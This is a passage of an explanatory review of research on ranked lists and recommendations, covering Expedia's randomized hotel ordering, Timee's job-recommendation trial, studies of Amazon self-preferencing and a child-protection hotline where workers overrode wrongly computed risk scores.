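When Expedia listed hotels in random order, travellers clicked the top hotels much more often, but a hotel's position had no detectable effect on whether they booked it after opening its page. Under Expedia's own ranking, travellers who clicked a hotel were also more likely to book it if it was in the top five. The random-order results suggest that this was because Expedia had put better hotels at the top. Someone with only the ordinary logs could have concluded instead that a high position makes a hotel seem better even after people have read about it.

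The two halves of the table are not directly comparable, because Expedia released a disproportionate number of searches that ended in a booking, especially from its own ranking. In the released data, about 82% of clicks under Expedia's ranking led to a booking, compared with 7% in random order. Odds ratios are a safer measure, because this kind of sampling leaves them roughly unchanged. Under Expedia's ranking, the odds of a booking after a click were more than a third higher in the top five places than in the lowest ones. In random order, the data rule out a difference of more than about 10%.

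People judged hotels fairly once they had clicked, but position still affected bookings because people could only book hotels they had opened. When hotels were listed in random order, moving one down ten places lowered its chance of being booked by about 0.12 percentage points, compared with an average chance of roughly 0.3%.

People may judge low-ranked hotels less fairly than the booking rate after clicks suggests. They may scroll a long way down only for a hotel that looks unusually suitable, or when they are determined to book. Either habit would raise the booking rate after clicks on low-ranked hotels and could hide a real bias against them. Ursu allows for the hotels' visible features, but not for how well a hotel suited a particular traveller.

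### Why people clicked the top hotels

Travellers may have clicked the top hotels because looking further down took effort, or because they expected Expedia to put the best ones first. Ursu tried to separate these explanations using advertisements for unnamed, discounted hotels, which Expedia often placed fifth on the page. The advertisement pushed the fifth hotel into sixth place but left the same four hotels above it. If people cared only about a hotel's rank among the other hotels, the advertisement should have made no difference.

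The fifth hotel's click rate was about two percentage points lower when an advertisement pushed it down the page. Ursu concludes that position matters because looking further down the page takes effort. The evidence for this is weaker than that on clicks and bookings, since the drop was only just statistically significant. It was also about three times the drop expected from the table for a one-place move at that point on the page. The advertisement may have drawn some clicks itself, which the data do not record, or made people stop reading.

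Ursu then put a price on position with a model in which a traveller sees a hotel's price and main features in the list, but has to open its page to learn the rest. Opening a page has a cost in effort:

cost = exp(k + δ × place in the list)

Moving a hotel down one place added the equivalent of $1.92 to this cost on average, according to the published article. The dissertation's figure was $2.64, ranging from $0.84 to $5.09 across four destinations. Most earlier estimates, which came from rankings that were not randomized, were higher, and one reached $35.

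The dissertation also simulates how much travellers would gain if Expedia ranked hotels by their estimated appeal. People who booked would be better off by $28.69 on average, about a fifth of the price they paid. At least 40% of this gain would come from searching less, and most of the rest from finding a more suitable hotel. This estimate is much less reliable than the effect on clicks. The same model produces the new ranking and estimates its benefit, and it implies a basic cost of more than $127 for opening one hotel's page, which Ursu acknowledges is hard to interpret.

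The Expedia data also leave out every search in which nobody clicked. In records from a similar travel site, only 23% of searches for hotels in Manhattan led to a click. A bad ranking may do much of its harm by making people give up without clicking, which the Expedia data cannot measure.

### Changing which jobs people see

Expedia's experiment changed the order of the hotels, whereas an experiment on Timee, a Japanese platform for jobs that last a day or less, changed which options people saw, so it is closer to excluding an option from the shortlist. Timee shows each worker 16 recommended jobs, according to *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026). Workers who mark a job as a favourite receive a notification whenever the employer posts a new shift. The first person to apply gets the shift.

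Timee's usual system recommends the 16 jobs that a worker is most likely to mark as favourites. She may like these jobs but have little chance of getting them, because a popular job may rarely have a shift available, and when it does, hundreds of other people may receive the same notification.

The new system gives each job a score that rises when the employer posts shifts, rises further when those shifts go unfilled, and falls as the job receives recommendations. As the system fills a worker's 16 places, it drops jobs with low scores. For each place, it picks the remaining job that the worker is most likely to favour.

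In simulations based on Timee's data, 57.6% of people looking for a shift found one with the usual recommendation system, and 70.0% did with a new one. The usual system recommended jobs with frequent shifts and jobs with hardly any about equally often, around 19 times each per round. The new system recommended jobs with frequent shifts about 36 times and jobs with hardly any about three times.

The researchers then tested it on the live platform from 12 January to 11 February 2026. They randomly assigned the new system to one of two neighbouring prefectures, Aomori, while Iwate kept the old one. They randomised by prefecture rather than by worker because workers in the same area compete for the same shifts, and a better list for one could have kept another from getting a job.

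| Outcome in Aomori, relative to Iwate | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts matched with a worker, per day | +9.0 | 4.4 |
| New favourites per day | −40 | 52 |
| Share of posted places filled | −0.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Chance that a recommendation led to a favourite | +0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| Chance that a favourite led to a shift | +0.1 points | 0.1 points |

More people found shifts, but the experiment covered only two prefectures, so any other change in one of them that month could have affected the results. The share of places filled did not rise, so some of the extra matches may have come from employers in Aomori posting more work. That share was already about 84% to 85% before the experiment, which left little room for improvement. Sekiya and colleagues expect the benefits to grow as workers build up more useful lists of favourites, though only simulations support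 this.

People were more likely to favour the new recommendations, which is surprising because the old system was designed to choose jobs they would favour. Sekiya and colleagues suggest that this happened because the new lists repeated fewer jobs, but their own estimates imply that repetition explains at most about a tenth of the increase. During the experiment, each earlier day on which a worker had seen a job lowered her chance of favouring it by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, and recommendations in Aomori had only 0.16 fewer such days on average.

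In the same experiment, workers were about ten percentage points less likely to favour the job in 16th place than the one in first. But the researchers did not randomise the order within the list, so this comparison has the same problem as the hotel example. Sekiya and colleagues treat the difference as descriptive, not as an effect of position. It is more plausibly an upper limit on that effect than an estimate of it.

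### Does Amazon favour its own products?

Timee takes a commission on every completed match, so it gains when workers find shifts. A shop that sells its own brands beside its competitors' has a reason to rank its own products higher than its customers would like. Ranking them this way is called self-preferencing. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023, alleging self-preferencing among other things, and the European Union's Digital Markets Act restricts the practice on the largest platforms.

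Researchers disagree about how much Amazon favours its own brands in search results. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, recorded real shoppers' searches and found that Amazon's brands ranked above products that looked similar. Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, used more than eight million search results and found that Amazon's brands had an average advantage of 24 places. But *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023) found no evidence that Amazon's unsponsored search results favoured its own brands over similar products.

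The disagreement arises partly because researchers have to decide which products count as similar. Waldfogel adjusts only for basic product characteristics and points out that Amazon's products may have advantages researchers cannot see, in which case a high rank would not prove bias. A change over time is more informative. Amazon's ranking advantage shrank shortly after the European Union designated it a "gatekeeper" under the new law in September 2023. The designation did not make the products worse, so Amazon probably chose to give them at least part of their earlier advantage.

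### Hiding Amazon's brands from shoppers

Amazon's customers may not be worse off even if it favours its own brands. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, tested this with a browser extension that could remove products from Amazon's pages without leaving a gap. They asked 1,579 frequent Amazon shoppers to choose products in six categories, such as batteries or paper towels. One in three of those who finished received one of the products they had chosen, along with whatever was left of $50, so participants had a reason to choose carefully. The extension hid Amazon's brands from one group, the same number of random products from another, and nothing from a third.

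Hiding Amazon's brands reduced their share of choices from 9% to 2%. The share did not fall to zero because people could still reach the products in other ways, such as through old orders. Shoppers instead chose products with similar prices and star ratings but far fewer reviews. They did not search longer, and they did not visit other shops more often over the next eight weeks. Among the 158 people who later rated a product they had received, those who could not see Amazon's brands were about as satisfied as the others, although only a large difference would be detectable in a group that small.

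The extension also moved the remaining products up the page, which allowed Farronato and colleagues to separate the effect of position from the quality of the products. They compared where Amazon had ranked a product with where the shopper saw it. They estimated that a product in 20th place is about a third less likely to be chosen than the same product in tenth place. As on Expedia, an estimate from ordinary logs would have been too high, at more than half, because the product Amazon ranks tenth is usually better in ways the data do not record.

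Farronato and colleagues then used a model of shoppers' preferences to estimate consumer surplus, the value people get from a purchase beyond what they pay. It came to $3.23 per search under Amazon's existing ranking.

| Change to the search results | Effect on consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Remove Amazon's brands | −5.4% |
| Remove the same number of random products | −3.0% |
| Move Amazon's brands down six places | −0.3% |

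Amazon's brands ranked six places higher than products that looked similar to shoppers. Removing that advantage would cost shoppers about one cent per search. Farronato and colleagues explain this by differences in taste. The average shopper values Amazon's brands about as much as other lesser-known brands, but some shoppers clearly prefer them and benefit from finding them near the top. Moving the brands down helps some people and harms others because people with different tastes share one ranking.

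Some of these losses are almost inevitable because the model gives every product some chance of being exactly what a shopper wants, so removing products nearly always lowers her estimated surplus. The random removals, which show the size of this effect, account for more than half of the 5.4%. The model is also built on the assumption that people choose what is best for them, given the effort of searching. If a high rank misleads someone into buying an inferior product, the purchase still counts as evidence that she liked it. Schleef's lottery experiment avoided this problem by measuring preferences first, and found a noticeable loss from a ranking that served the platform.

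The estimates also cover only the short run. If Amazon discouraged other companies from selling on its site by favouring its own brands, shoppers could lose more later. For everyday household products, the results suggest that a modest bias in the ranking does little immediate harm, because the page contains dozens of close substitutes. This reasoning would not apply to a diagnosis, where only one option is right. (Fradkin became an Amazon employee in August 2025, after the research was complete.)

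### When a fault showed the wrong scores

A software fault once gave child-protection workers false information, something researchers could not ethically do to study their reactions. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. A computer model gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, the system miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. The researchers later worked out what the scores should have been.

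The workers often overrode the wrong scores. They were less likely to follow the model's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong than when it was right, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them. In the theoretical models, this kind of independent evidence makes a person and an algorithm more accurate together.

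The result is more encouraging than many of the laboratory findings, where people often followed wrong suggestions. The workers were experienced, and their decisions had serious consequences. The errors may also have been easier to catch than usual, because faulty inputs can produce a score that plainly doesn't fit the case, whereas a working model tends to fail on cases that people find difficult too. The researchers also judged the displayed scores against the model's corrected scores, which could themselves be wrong about the danger to a child.

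The algorithm scored one report at a time rather than ranking several. The workers did not have to pick one report from a list, and a low score did not remove a report from view, so the case provides no evidence about order effects or exclusion. It does show that people can resist an algorithm's error when they can see its output and have their own information to check it against. Someone choosing from a shortlist can do the same when the algorithm has ranked an option too high, but not when it has left out the best option, because the list doesn't show her that option.
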